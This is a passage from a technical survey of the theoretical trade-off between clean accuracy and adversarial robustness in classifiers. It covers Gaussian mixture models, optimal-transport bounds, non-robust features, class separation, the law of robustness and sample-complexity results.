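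In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution the change can be much more abrupt. With p still 0.95 but 10,000 weak features and η = 0.1, a classifier has 99.97% clean accuracy if it predicts the sign of the weak features' average when that average is more than 0.075 from zero, and the sign of x₁ otherwise. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can move the average from about 0.1y to about −0.05y, which is short of the cutoff on the wrong side. The prediction then depends on x₁, so robust accuracy is at least 94.4%. No classifier could have much higher robust accuracy at this budget, because even a budget of 0.1 lets an attacker remove all the information in the weak features and leave only x₁, which is right 95% of the time.

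With a budget of 0.2, the theorem applies, and any classifier with 99.97% clean accuracy has at most 0.6% robust accuracy. For this distribution, the trade-off goes from negligible to almost total as the budget rises by a third. The requirement that ε be at least 2η is therefore essential to the result.

Real images presumably contain features of many strengths. A given perturbation budget would reverse some of them, weaken others and barely affect the rest, so a gradual trade-off seems more likely than a sudden one.

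### No conflict under ℓ2, unless the classes are unequal

The ℓ∞ norm is also essential, because it lets the attacker change all 400 weak features by the full budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the robust accuracy of a linear classifier on the balanced mixture is Φ(⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖₂ − ε). The attack subtracts the same ε for any weights, so the weights with the best clean accuracy also have the best robust accuracy. In the example, an ℓ2 budget of 1 lowers the Bayes classifier's accuracy from 99.8% to 96.6%.

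Dobriban and colleagues prove that no nonlinear classifier does better either. Their proof uses the fact that, under an isotropic Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability of all equally probable regions when each expands by ε in every direction. An attacker who can move inputs by up to ε expands the region of misclassified inputs in this way, so a flat decision boundary leaves the fewest inputs exposed.

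The conflict returns when one class is more common. Let π be the share of positive examples and let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is zero for balanced classes. If ε is less than ‖μ‖₂, the most robust classifier predicts the sign of

(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)·⟨x, μ⟩ − q/2.

Setting ε = 0 gives the Bayes classifier. An attack has the same effect as moving the two classes closer together. The more the classes overlap, the less an input helps predict its label and the more a classifier should favour the common class. The best classifier under attack can differ from the Bayes classifier only in its threshold. The thresholds do differ when q ≠ 0, so no single classifier can then be best for both clean and robust accuracy.

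Dobriban and colleagues plot the case ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Their formulas give these accuracies:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Most robust classifier | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |
| Always predicts the common class | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Overall accuracy changes by only two or three points each way, but all of the loss is in the rare class. Under attack, the Bayes classifier does slightly worse than a classifier that ignores the input.

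CIFAR-10's ten classes are equal in size, so this two-class result does not directly explain the losses there. With three classes, however, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are nearly equal in size. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes on a line, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, and show that a classifier can become more robust by never predicting the middle class. If the middle class's region is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every input in it out one side or the other. The region then only takes space from its neighbours, so the most robust classifier either makes it wider than 2ε or removes it. A small change in the class shares can make the most robust classifier jump from one solution to the other.

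### The lowest robust error that any classifier can reach

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*) show how much robust error is unavoidable for non-Gaussian data by pairing inputs with different labels. If two such inputs are within 2ε of each other, an attacker can make them identical, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

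Suppose a dataset has four positive and four negative inputs, and at most two pairs of this kind can be formed without reusing an input. Every classifier then gets at least two of the eight inputs wrong under attack, a robust error of at least 25%. A classic theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier achieves exactly 25%.

For a continuous distribution, the pairing becomes an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to rearrange one probability distribution into another. Here, moving probability from x to x′ costs 0 if an attacker could make the two inputs identical and 1 if not. If the classes are equally common and C is the lowest total cost, then

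lowest possible robust error = (1 − C)/2.

On the striped interval described earlier, every positive point can be paired with a negative point one stripe away. The transport cost is therefore 0, and the lowest robust error is 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, derive an equivalent formula with a shorter proof.

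For two balanced Gaussian classes, Bhagoji and colleagues show that the attacker's best strategy is to shift each class towards the other by a fixed amount. In the example with 400 weak features, a budget of 0.2 lowers the first mean from 2 to 1.8 and is more than enough to cancel the weak means of 0.1. This leaves two Gaussians with means of ±1.8 along one axis, which no classifier can separate with an accuracy above Φ(1.8) = 96.4%. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches this accuracy, so no neural network, however large, could be more robust on these data.

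In the same analysis, one classifier is best at every perturbation budget when the set of allowed perturbations has the same shape as the spread of the data, as with an ℓ2 ball and an isotropic Gaussian. Otherwise, the best classifier usually changes with the budget, which creates the conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) studies an attacker who instead shifts the data distribution as a whole, and also finds that the trade-off vanishes under ℓ2.

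The transport bound limits how robust any classifier can be, but a high value does not by itself prove that a trade-off exists. There is a trade-off only if the most robust classifier is not also the most accurate. In the balanced ℓ2 case, the lowest robust error is well above the lowest clean error, yet the same classifier attains both.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Under ℓ∞, the classes were so well separated that the bound was of little interest. Under ℓ2, the bound became substantial at large budgets, but adversarially trained networks did clearly worse than the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Above an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training failed to converge. The overlap between these classes therefore explains only part of the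 networks' robust error.

Pydi and Jog obtained non-zero bounds for the same three datasets and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. At the budgets they used, no classifier could be fully robust even on the training images. But any dataset with two or more classes gives a non-zero bound at a large enough budget, so the result matters only if the budget is realistic. The bound for the full distribution could also be higher, because a larger sample might include closer pairs.

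### Robust and non-robust features in real images

The distribution with one strong and many weak features is relevant to image classification only if real images contain features like the weak ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) aims to show that they do.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each input:

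E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature is correlated with the label but does not stay correlated under attack. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, each weak feature has a correlation of about η with the label, and an attacker with a budget of 2η can change it to −η.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image, altered it until its values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network nearly matched those of x, and gave it x's label. The features that the robust network used should then still predict the label, while other features should come from the unrelated image and not predict it. A new network trained normally on these images had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure with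 a normally trained network in place of the robust one, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

Their other experiment removed the useful robust features instead. They chose a new class for each image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that class. They then added the perturbed image to a new training set, labelled with the new class. To a person, nearly the whole training set looked mislabelled. Yet a network trained on it in the ordinary way classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. It could only have learned to do this from the perturbations, because nothing visible in the training images linked the label "cat" to cats.

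These experiments are strong evidence that image datasets contain useful, non-robust features and that ordinary networks learn them, but much weaker evidence that the data make a trade-off unavoidable. That would also require the robust features to be insufficient for identifying the class, as x₁ is when p is below 1. If the visible shape of a cat were enough to identify every cat, a classifier could ignore the non-robust features without losing accuracy. The experiments do not measure how accurate the best possible classifier based only on robust features would be.

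Tsipras and colleagues come closer to testing this with linear classifiers that distinguish the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. They ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and trained ordinary classifiers on the most strongly correlated ones. As they included weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, as in their theoretical model. But a nonlinear classifier might have combined the strong pixels well enough to make the weak ones unnecessary.

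Non-robust features may not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of trained weights. Removing a blind spot need not reduce clean accuracy, so the more blind spots a network has, the less of its fragility the data distribution can explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should be called useful, arguing that a useful feature should also help a network learn good general representations of images, not only predict the given labels.

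### When a perturbation changes the true label

All of these results assume that an input keeps its original label after the attack. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that this assumption creates an illusory trade-off. If a small perturbation changes a picture's true class, a classifier that changes its prediction to match is correct, but the usual definition of robust error counts the new prediction as an error.

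They therefore compare the classifier with a reference classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if the reference gives the same label before and after it, while the tested classifier changes from the right label to the wrong one. They prove that if the reference is a Bayes classifier, minimising any weighted sum of clean risk and this new adversarial risk again gives a Bayes classifier. This is because a Bayes classifier used as its own reference changes its label only where the reference does, so its adversarial risk is zero. On the striped interval, for example, a perturbation that crosses into the next stripe changes the true label, so it no longer counts as adversarial.

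Whether this resolves the conflict depends on the reference. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, the Bayes classifier relies on the weak features, so reversing them changes the reference label and the trade-off disappears. But people who build robust classifiers usually want them to agree with human vision, and a person might not see the weak features. That person would still assign the attacked image to its original class and consider a classifier wrong if it changed its answer. Suggala and colleagues accept that a trade-off can return when the reference is not a Bayes classifier. Their definition removes the conflict in cases like the stripes, where the true label changes, but not in the case Ilyas and colleagues describe, where accurate prediction depends on patterns people can't see.

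They also identify a margin condition under which the usual definition causes no trade-off. The condition holds if, for some Bayes classifier, an input almost never lies within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently. Their example has two squares separated by a gap of width 2, with 30% of the labels in each square flipped at random. Adversarially trained linear classifiers kept the lowest possible clean error of 30% for ℓ∞ budgets up to 1, but larger budgets could raise it. Random label noise alone therefore does not cause a trade-off if the boundary runs through empty space.

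Without the margin condition, they prove that minimising clean error plus λ times boundary error stops giving a Bayes classifier once λ is large enough. Robust error corresponds to λ = 1, and a larger λ penalises boundary error more heavily than clean error, which eventually favours a constant classifier. The result therefore does not show that clean and robust accuracy always conflict when the condition fails. The balanced Gaussian mixture violates the condition at every budget, but its Bayes classifier is also the most robust one under ℓ2, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary to rule out a trade-off.

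Ordinary training may fail to find a robust classifier even when the data allow one that is also accurate, so an accurate network's fragility is not by itself evidence that the two goals conflict. Suggala and colleagues consider data that vary in only a few of many dimensions. The weights on the unused dimensions do not affect clean predictions, so many classifiers share the lowest clean error. Gradient descent leaves those weights near their random starting values, and a small ℓ∞ attack along the unused dimensions can then change at least 95% of the predictions.

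Suggala and colleagues cite user studies which suggest that the image benchmark CIFAR-10 violates the margin condition for ℓ∞ perturbations above 0.1, about three times the usual budget of 8/255. They left open whether the condition holds for smaller perturbations, including those within the usual budget.

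## Separated data, and classifiers too simple to be robust

In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, accuracy and robustness conflict because the classes overlap. An attacker can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Yang and colleagues argue that image classes do not overlap in this way, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist.

### How far apart image classes are

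Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. In four datasets, they measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels, first within the training set and then between the test and training sets. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. As a control, they repeated the measurements after giving every image a random label.

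| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Closest training pair, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine groups. The figures with true labels leave out three SVHN images and a handful from Restricted ImageNet, which were mostly duplicates with conflicting labels.

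With the true labels, every distance in the table is more than 2ε, so r is larger than the usual budget.

### Separation allows a perfect classifier

If the whole distribution is r-separated, a simple rule gives 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for every budget below r. For each class i, let

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i) / r,

and predict the class with the smallest f_i. Take an input x of class y and move it by less than r. The moved input is still less than r from class y, because x itself belongs to that class. Every other class was at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than r from the moved input. The prediction is therefore still y. (At a distance of exactly r, two classes can tie.)

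This classifier is also smooth, so a robust classifier for separated classes does not need scores that change abruptly. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Moving a point changes its distance to any set by at most the distance moved, so each f_i is 1/r-Lipschitz.

Trained networks are often much steeper. Yang and colleagues estimated how fast the outputs of CIFAR-10 networks could change within the attack budget. The average was 426 after ordinary training, 26 after adversarial training and 13 for the smoothest network trained with TRADES. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0%, 43.5% and 48.6% respectively. But clean accuracy was 93.8% for the ordinary network and only about 84% for the other two, even though, by the theorem, smoothness need not reduce accuracy. The adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.8% of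 its unaltered training images, so it lost accuracy only on new images.

### Why distances in a sample prove little

The theorem depends on the distances between all images that could occur, but the table covers only images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues reply that if closer pairs exist, they must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so high clean and robust accuracy should at least be possible on those sets. To show that a neural network can represent a classifier with both, they trained one with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy.

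The random labels weaken this argument. With random labels, the closest differently labelled pair in CIFAR-10 is still 0.125 apart, about twice 2ε. A robust classifier therefore also exists for the randomly labelled training images, but it would be useless on new images. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image barely changes, from 0.479 with the true labels to 0.476 with random ones. Most of the separation on CIFAR-10 seems to arise because any two of its images differ substantially at some pixel, regardless of what they show. MNIST gives better evidence, because its smallest distance is three times larger with the true labels than with random ones.

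A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that distribution. In their example with 10,000 weak features of mean ±0.03 and variance 1, two inputs will almost always differ a lot on at least one feature. By a rough calculation, the closest differently labelled pair among 50,000 inputs would be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attack budget of 0.06.

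This also undermines part of Yang and colleagues' reply to Tsipras and colleagues. They point out that the impossibility theorem holds only if the budget is at least twice the mean of the weak features, whereas the usual image budgets are far below the separation r. But r depends on the largest difference between two whole inputs, while the mean of a weak feature describes a slight average difference between the classes. In the example, r would be about 2.2 for the sample, but a budget of 0.06 is still enough to reverse every weak feature.

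The measured distances rule out one simple explanation of the trade-off, that the benchmarks contain many nearly identical images with different labels. They do not establish whether the features that generalise to new images are strong enough to remain predictive under attack.

### Accurate linear classifiers that cannot be robust

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, it may lie outside the model class. In an example by Nakkiran, each of d features is −1 or +1 and equals the label y with probability 0.51, independently of the others. With 40,000 features, the sum of y·x_i has mean 800 and standard deviation 200, so a linear classifier that adds up the features is right more than 99.99% of the time.

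An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/2 can lower this sum by 20,000, which makes the linear classifier wrong on nearly every input. A nonlinear classifier can first round each feature to the nearer of −1 and +1. Rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so this classifier stays more than 99.99% accurate under attack.

No linear classifier can do the same. For weights w, the average margin is at most 0.02‖w‖₁, because y·x_i has mean 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. The attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁. If ε is above 0.02, the classifier survives only when chance lifts the margin far above its mean, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this happens:

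robust accuracy ≤ exp( −(ε − 0.02)²·‖w‖₁² / (2‖w‖₂²) ).

(Nakkiran gives the mean as 0.01, which appears to be a slip, so the result starts at a budget of 0.02.)

For a classifier that puts equal weight on k features and ignores the rest, ‖w‖₁²/‖w‖₂² equals k. Using one feature gives 51% accuracy with or without the attack. Using 101 features raises clean accuracy to only 58%, but at a budget of 1/2 it already limits robust accuracy to less than 0.001%. Nakkiran turns this into a general trade-off for such equally weighted classifiers:

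robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1,

where the constant γ > 0 depends on ε but not on the number of features. The proof covers only weights of 0 and 1, so it does not give a trade-off curve for all linear classifiers. The weaker statement that robust error stays above some fixed level does hold for all of them.

The classes in this example are not separated, because any pattern of features can occur with either label. Separation guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but the example shows that a nearly perfect one can exist without it.

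Nakkiran's other example shows that robustness can require a much more complex classifier than accuracy does, not just a small addition such as rounding. The input contains a random string of bits z and one extra number equal to ε·g(z), where g is a function with values 0 and 1. The label is g(z). An ordinary classifier can read the label off the extra number. A perturbation of size ε can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g from z. If g is a typical random function, this takes time exponential in the length of z.

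Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but notes that g only has to be too hard for the networks in use. Whether image classification is like this is an empirical question.

### Are current networks too simple?

Prach and Lampert found that capacity does not currently limit robust networks on CIFAR-10. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks, which are strongly restricted in the functions they can represent. One of these networks provably classified almost all training images correctly under any ℓ2 perturbation of length 1, about seven times the usual budget of 36/255. It did much worse on test images, so the result, like Yin and colleagues', shows only that there is enough capacity to fit the existing training images robustly.

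They also trained two networks with the same architecture but different losses. One reached 93.2% clean accuracy and the other reached 61.7% certified accuracy. The result shows that a network can classify new images well despite the restriction on its outputs, but not that a single network can reach both accuracies.

A large network may still behave like a simple one if training never finds the more complex functions it can represent. An experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial data in which the two classes alternate in five bands along the simple features and seven bands along the more complex ones. When the allowed perturbations were small, adversarially trained networks relied only on the simple features. When they were larger, perfect robustness required both kinds of feature, and adversarial training produced classifiers that did no better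 than guessing. The networks had 2,000 units per layer, so the training procedure seems a more likely cause of the failure than their size.

Results on real images are less clear. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that making networks more complex tended to improve robustness to PGD and three other gradient-based attacks. But making networks simpler could still improve robustness to Pixle, an attack that uses only the network's scores. Perhaps the added complexity mainly made the gradients less useful to an attacker, in which case the networks did not become much more robust.

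### The law of robustness

How many parameters would a network need to be both smooth and accurate on its training data? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound. Let p be the number of parameters, and let σ² be the label noise, meaning the average variance of y when x is known. With high probability, every function f in the class satisfies

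(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ σ² − τ  ⟹  Lip(f) ≥ c·(τ/σ)·√(nd/p),

where Lip(f) is the smallest L for which f is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2, τ is how far the training error falls below the noise, and c hides constants and logarithmic factors. If p is close to n, a function that fits this well has a Lipschitz constant of order √d or more. Keeping the constant bounded takes about nd parameters, or d times as many as merely fitting the data.

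The theorem assumes that the function depends smoothly on its parameters, that the parameters are not enormous, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Under isoperimetry, an L-Lipschitz function of a random input is almost always close to its average:

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) ),

with c now a constant of the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians have this property, as do uniform distributions on spheres. Mixtures of a limited number of such distributions are also allowed.

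The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of −1 and +1. A smooth function's outputs concentrate around one average, so it takes at least one of these two values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). About half of the n labels equal that value, so the chance that one fixed function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves roughly like a finite collection of exp(p) functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit all the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

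Bubeck and Sellke also show that this count is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly far apart, which is the same effect that separated the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. One can therefore place a smooth bump of height y_i at each training point. The resulting function fits any labels, and storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

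The law depends on label noise. Without it, the correct function could be smooth and belong to a class with very few parameters. With noise, the training error can fall below σ² only if the function has memorised some of the noise. A function that predicts the average label for each input has a training error of about σ², so the law does not restrict it. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

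The law therefore limits robust memorisation of training data, not clean accuracy on new inputs. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random and the rest follow a simple, smooth rule. That rule is the Bayes classifier and needs few parameters, so a small network could learn it and be both robust and as accurate as possible on new inputs, while failing to fit about 10% of its training labels.

### How many parameters the law asks for

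Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks, though they say the comparison is speculative. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If d is the number of dimensions in which the images actually vary, perhaps 15 to 150, the law predicts 1 million to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 billion to 100 billion, around a hundred times more than the robust networks of 2021 had.

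The factor of d depends on the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) assumes only that the inputs are bounded, and its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/p), without d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) treats distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits, such as products of Laplace distributions. The original rate still holds for these if p is at most about n, up to logarithms. For larger models the bound falls to order n√d/p, and Peter constructs a case in which it can't be improved.

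These rates imply very different model sizes. The last column uses CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 3,072 pixel values, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Assumption about the inputs | Parameters needed to keep Lip(f) bounded | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | nd | 154 million |
| Exponential tails | n√d | 2.8 million |
| Bounded inputs only | n | 50,000 |

Nobody knows which row describes photographs, but even the largest count does not explain the results on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, on the original images, and it reached only 57% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues later trained on 50 million generated images, for which nd is about 150 billion. Their network had far fewer parameters than that and was much more robust, so a network evidently does not have to memorise its training set smoothly to benefit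 from more images.

The law began as a conjecture about two-layer networks with weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke's result does not cover this case because it assumes bounded parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for all continuous, piecewise-linear activation functions.

### Unrestricted classifiers when the classes touch

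If simple model classes are the problem, a learner with no restrictions should lose little accuracy by becoming robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a result of this kind for two classes. They compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest robust error of all possible classifiers. Inside any bounded region, the distance between the two is at most

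- of order √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners;
- of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

The result holds for perturbations in any norm, with "smooth" defined to suit the norm. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is useless for images because it equals 0.999 when ε = 0.031 and d = 3,072.

The theorem requires the data to be non-degenerate. Let ρ₁(x) and ρ₀(x) be the densities of positive and negative inputs, weighted by how common each class is. The Bayes classifier predicts "positive" where ρ₁ is larger. Non-degeneracy means that

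- ρ₀ + ρ₁ is positive everywhere, so inputs can occur anywhere;
- both densities are continuous, and Lipschitz near the Bayes boundary;
- near the boundary, the difference between ρ₁ and ρ₀ grows at least in proportion to the distance from it.

These conditions exclude the separated classes that Yang and colleagues consider. The Bayes boundary could lie anywhere in the empty gap between the classes, so there is no single boundary to measure from. The conditions also exclude Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, whose strong feature takes only two values and so has no density.

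To see why the boundary can't move far, suppose the most robust classifier predicts "positive" at a point a distance D beyond the Bayes boundary, where negative inputs are more common. Changing its prediction to "negative" in a ball near that point would make negative inputs within some radius r safe from attack, but would expose positive inputs within r + 2ε. The larger ball has (1 + 2ε/r)^d times the volume of the smaller one, or roughly 1 + 2dε/r times. The change would lower the robust error if the surplus of negative inputs, which is proportional to D, outweighed this extra volume. But no change can lower the robust error of the most robust classifier, so D can be at most of order dε/r.

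Near a corner, the ball has to fit between the point and the Bayes boundary, so its radius r is proportional to D. D² is then of order dε, so D is of order √(dε). Near a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius fits, so D is of order dε.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the square root with a right-angled corner in the plane. Rounding off the tip at scale r shortens the boundary and lowers the robust error by about εr, but it raises the clean error by about r³. These two changes are about the same size when r is about √ε.

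### From distance to clean accuracy

A small distance between boundaries is not the same as a small loss of clean accuracy, but the second follows from the first. This step is a deduction from the theorem's assumptions rather than a result that Morris and colleagues state. The proof confines all disagreement between the two classifiers to a band of some width h on either side of the Bayes boundary. Where they disagree, the robust classifier's extra clean error is the integral of |ρ₁ − ρ₀|. The two densities are equal on the boundary and Lipschitz near it, so at distance s they differ by at most Λs for some constant Λ. If S is the area of the boundary within the region, then

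extra clean error ≲ S · ∫₀^h Λs ds = S·Λ·h²/2,

up to a constant factor that allows for both sides and for corners. A shift of h costs only about h², because near the boundary the Bayes classifier is itself wrong almost half the time. The loss of clean accuracy is therefore at most of order ε when the boundary has corners and ε² when it is smooth.

The unbalanced Gaussian mixture discussed earlier, with a mean of length 1 and 20% positive examples, provides a check. By Dobriban and colleagues' formula, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 moves the best threshold by 0.077 and lowers clean accuracy by about 0.044 percentage points. Halving the budget reduces that drop to 0.010 points, roughly a quarter as much.

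For touching classes with smooth densities, the unavoidable trade-off disappears quickly as the budget shrinks. The required budget depends on the distribution. The constants also grow with the dimension. In the smooth case, the bound on the distance is proportional to dε, which is about 95 for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. No two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the bound is uninformative there unless the remaining constant is very small.

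A version of the theorem covers classifiers fitted to n random examples, but it requires n to be enormous. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, n must be at least ε^(−3d/2) if the boundary has corners and slightly more than ε^(−2d) if it is smooth. Morris and colleagues explain that the examples must be dense enough to reveal the boundary wherever it lies, and that even one example in every ball of radius ε would take about ε^(−d). With the dimension and ε used for CIFAR-10, a boundary with corners would require more than 10^6,900 images. This many examples are enough for the proof, but learning may not require so many. Images that vary in far fewer than d dimensions might need far fewer examples, but the theorem does not cover them because it assumes that the inputs fill a region of the full d-dimensional space.

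## How many examples robust learning needs

Morris and colleagues' theorem leaves open how many examples robust learning needs. For one simple distribution, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how the number any learner needs grows with the dimension, up to a logarithmic factor.

### One example for clean accuracy, about √d for robust accuracy

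The distribution is again a balanced Gaussian mixture. Given the label y, the input x has mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. The vector μ has length √d, so its typical coordinate is about 1 in size, while σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). Each feature on its own is therefore very noisy.

Suppose the learner uses the average of y_i·x_i over n examples as its weights w. This average is μ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate, which gives

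clean accuracy ≈ Φ( √d / (σ·√(1 + σ²/n)) ).

With one example and σ = c·d^(1/4), accuracy is roughly Φ(1/c²) in any high dimension d, so c = 0.65 gives 99%. The classifier's weights are then mostly noise, but that noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so the products of the two largely cancel when the classifier adds them up.

An attacker can exploit noise in the weights, because an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and noise in any coordinate adds to ‖w‖₁. With one example, ‖w‖₁ is of order σd and the average margin is about d, so the classifier withstands budgets up to about 1/σ, which shrinks as the dimension grows. To withstand a fixed budget ε, the learner must reduce the noise per coordinate, σ/√n, to about 1/ε, which takes about ε²σ² examples, or ε²√d.

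Schmidt and colleagues prove that 64ε²√d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also prove that no learner can do much better than 50% if

n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d).

In the proof of the lower bound, the coordinates of μ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of μ, written m, is the average multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Given only these examples, a new positive input follows a Gaussian centred on m, and a negative one follows the same Gaussian centred on −m. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε in absolute value, an attacker can subtract y·m from every input and make the classes indistinguishable. More examples make m larger, until some of its coordinates exceed ε. The logarithm comes from requiring the largest of d coordinates to stay below ε.

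### The numbers for 3,072 dimensions

For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The upper bound is then 222 examples at a budget of 1/4. The lower bound is less than one example for every budget up to 1, even with σ as large as d^(1/4), so it is useless here. At a budget of 1/4, the lower bound would rule out learning from a single example only if the inputs had almost four million dimensions.

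Calculating directly from the Gaussian formulas is more informative. Let σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, with μ again drawn at random. Once the examples are fixed, m replaces the class mean, so soft-thresholding m gives the best robust accuracy any learner could reach on average.

| Examples | Clean accuracy, averaging | Robust accuracy, averaging | Best possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 1.4% | 54% |
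| 5 | over 99.99% | 54% | 91% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 14 | over 99.99% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

Robust learning therefore needs about nine times as many examples as clean learning to reach the same accuracy, or fourteen times as many if the learner simply averages.

But clean and robust accuracy do not conflict in this example. With unlimited data, w approaches μ and both accuracies are almost 100%. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) observe in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that a sufficiently accurate linear classifier must also be robust in this model, because ‖w‖₁ is never more than √d·‖w‖₂. With the numbers above, "sufficiently accurate" means a clean error below about 1.5 in 100 million. Two classifiers can therefore behave very differently under attack even when their clean accuracies are too close to distinguish on any ordinary test set. The result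 explains why robust accuracy lags behind clean accuracy when data are scarce, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

How many extra examples robustness requires also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model with features of −1 and +1, like Nakkiran's. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature needs only one example, for any perturbation budget below 1. A similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. For guarantees that cover every distribution, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) prove in *Adversarially Robust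 PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than standard learning, provided the learner may output a classifier from outside the original class.

### How correctly labelled examples can raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues do explain a loss of clean accuracy. In their model, the target is a noiseless linear function, y = ⟨x, θ*⟩, and the allowed perturbations never change its value. The true weights θ* belong to the model class and have zero clean error and zero robust error, so neither the distribution nor the class forces a trade-off.

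There are fewer examples than dimensions, so many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. The learner picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Robust training adds perturbed copies of the examples with their correct targets, and the learner then picks the smallest-norm vector that fits both the original examples and the copies.

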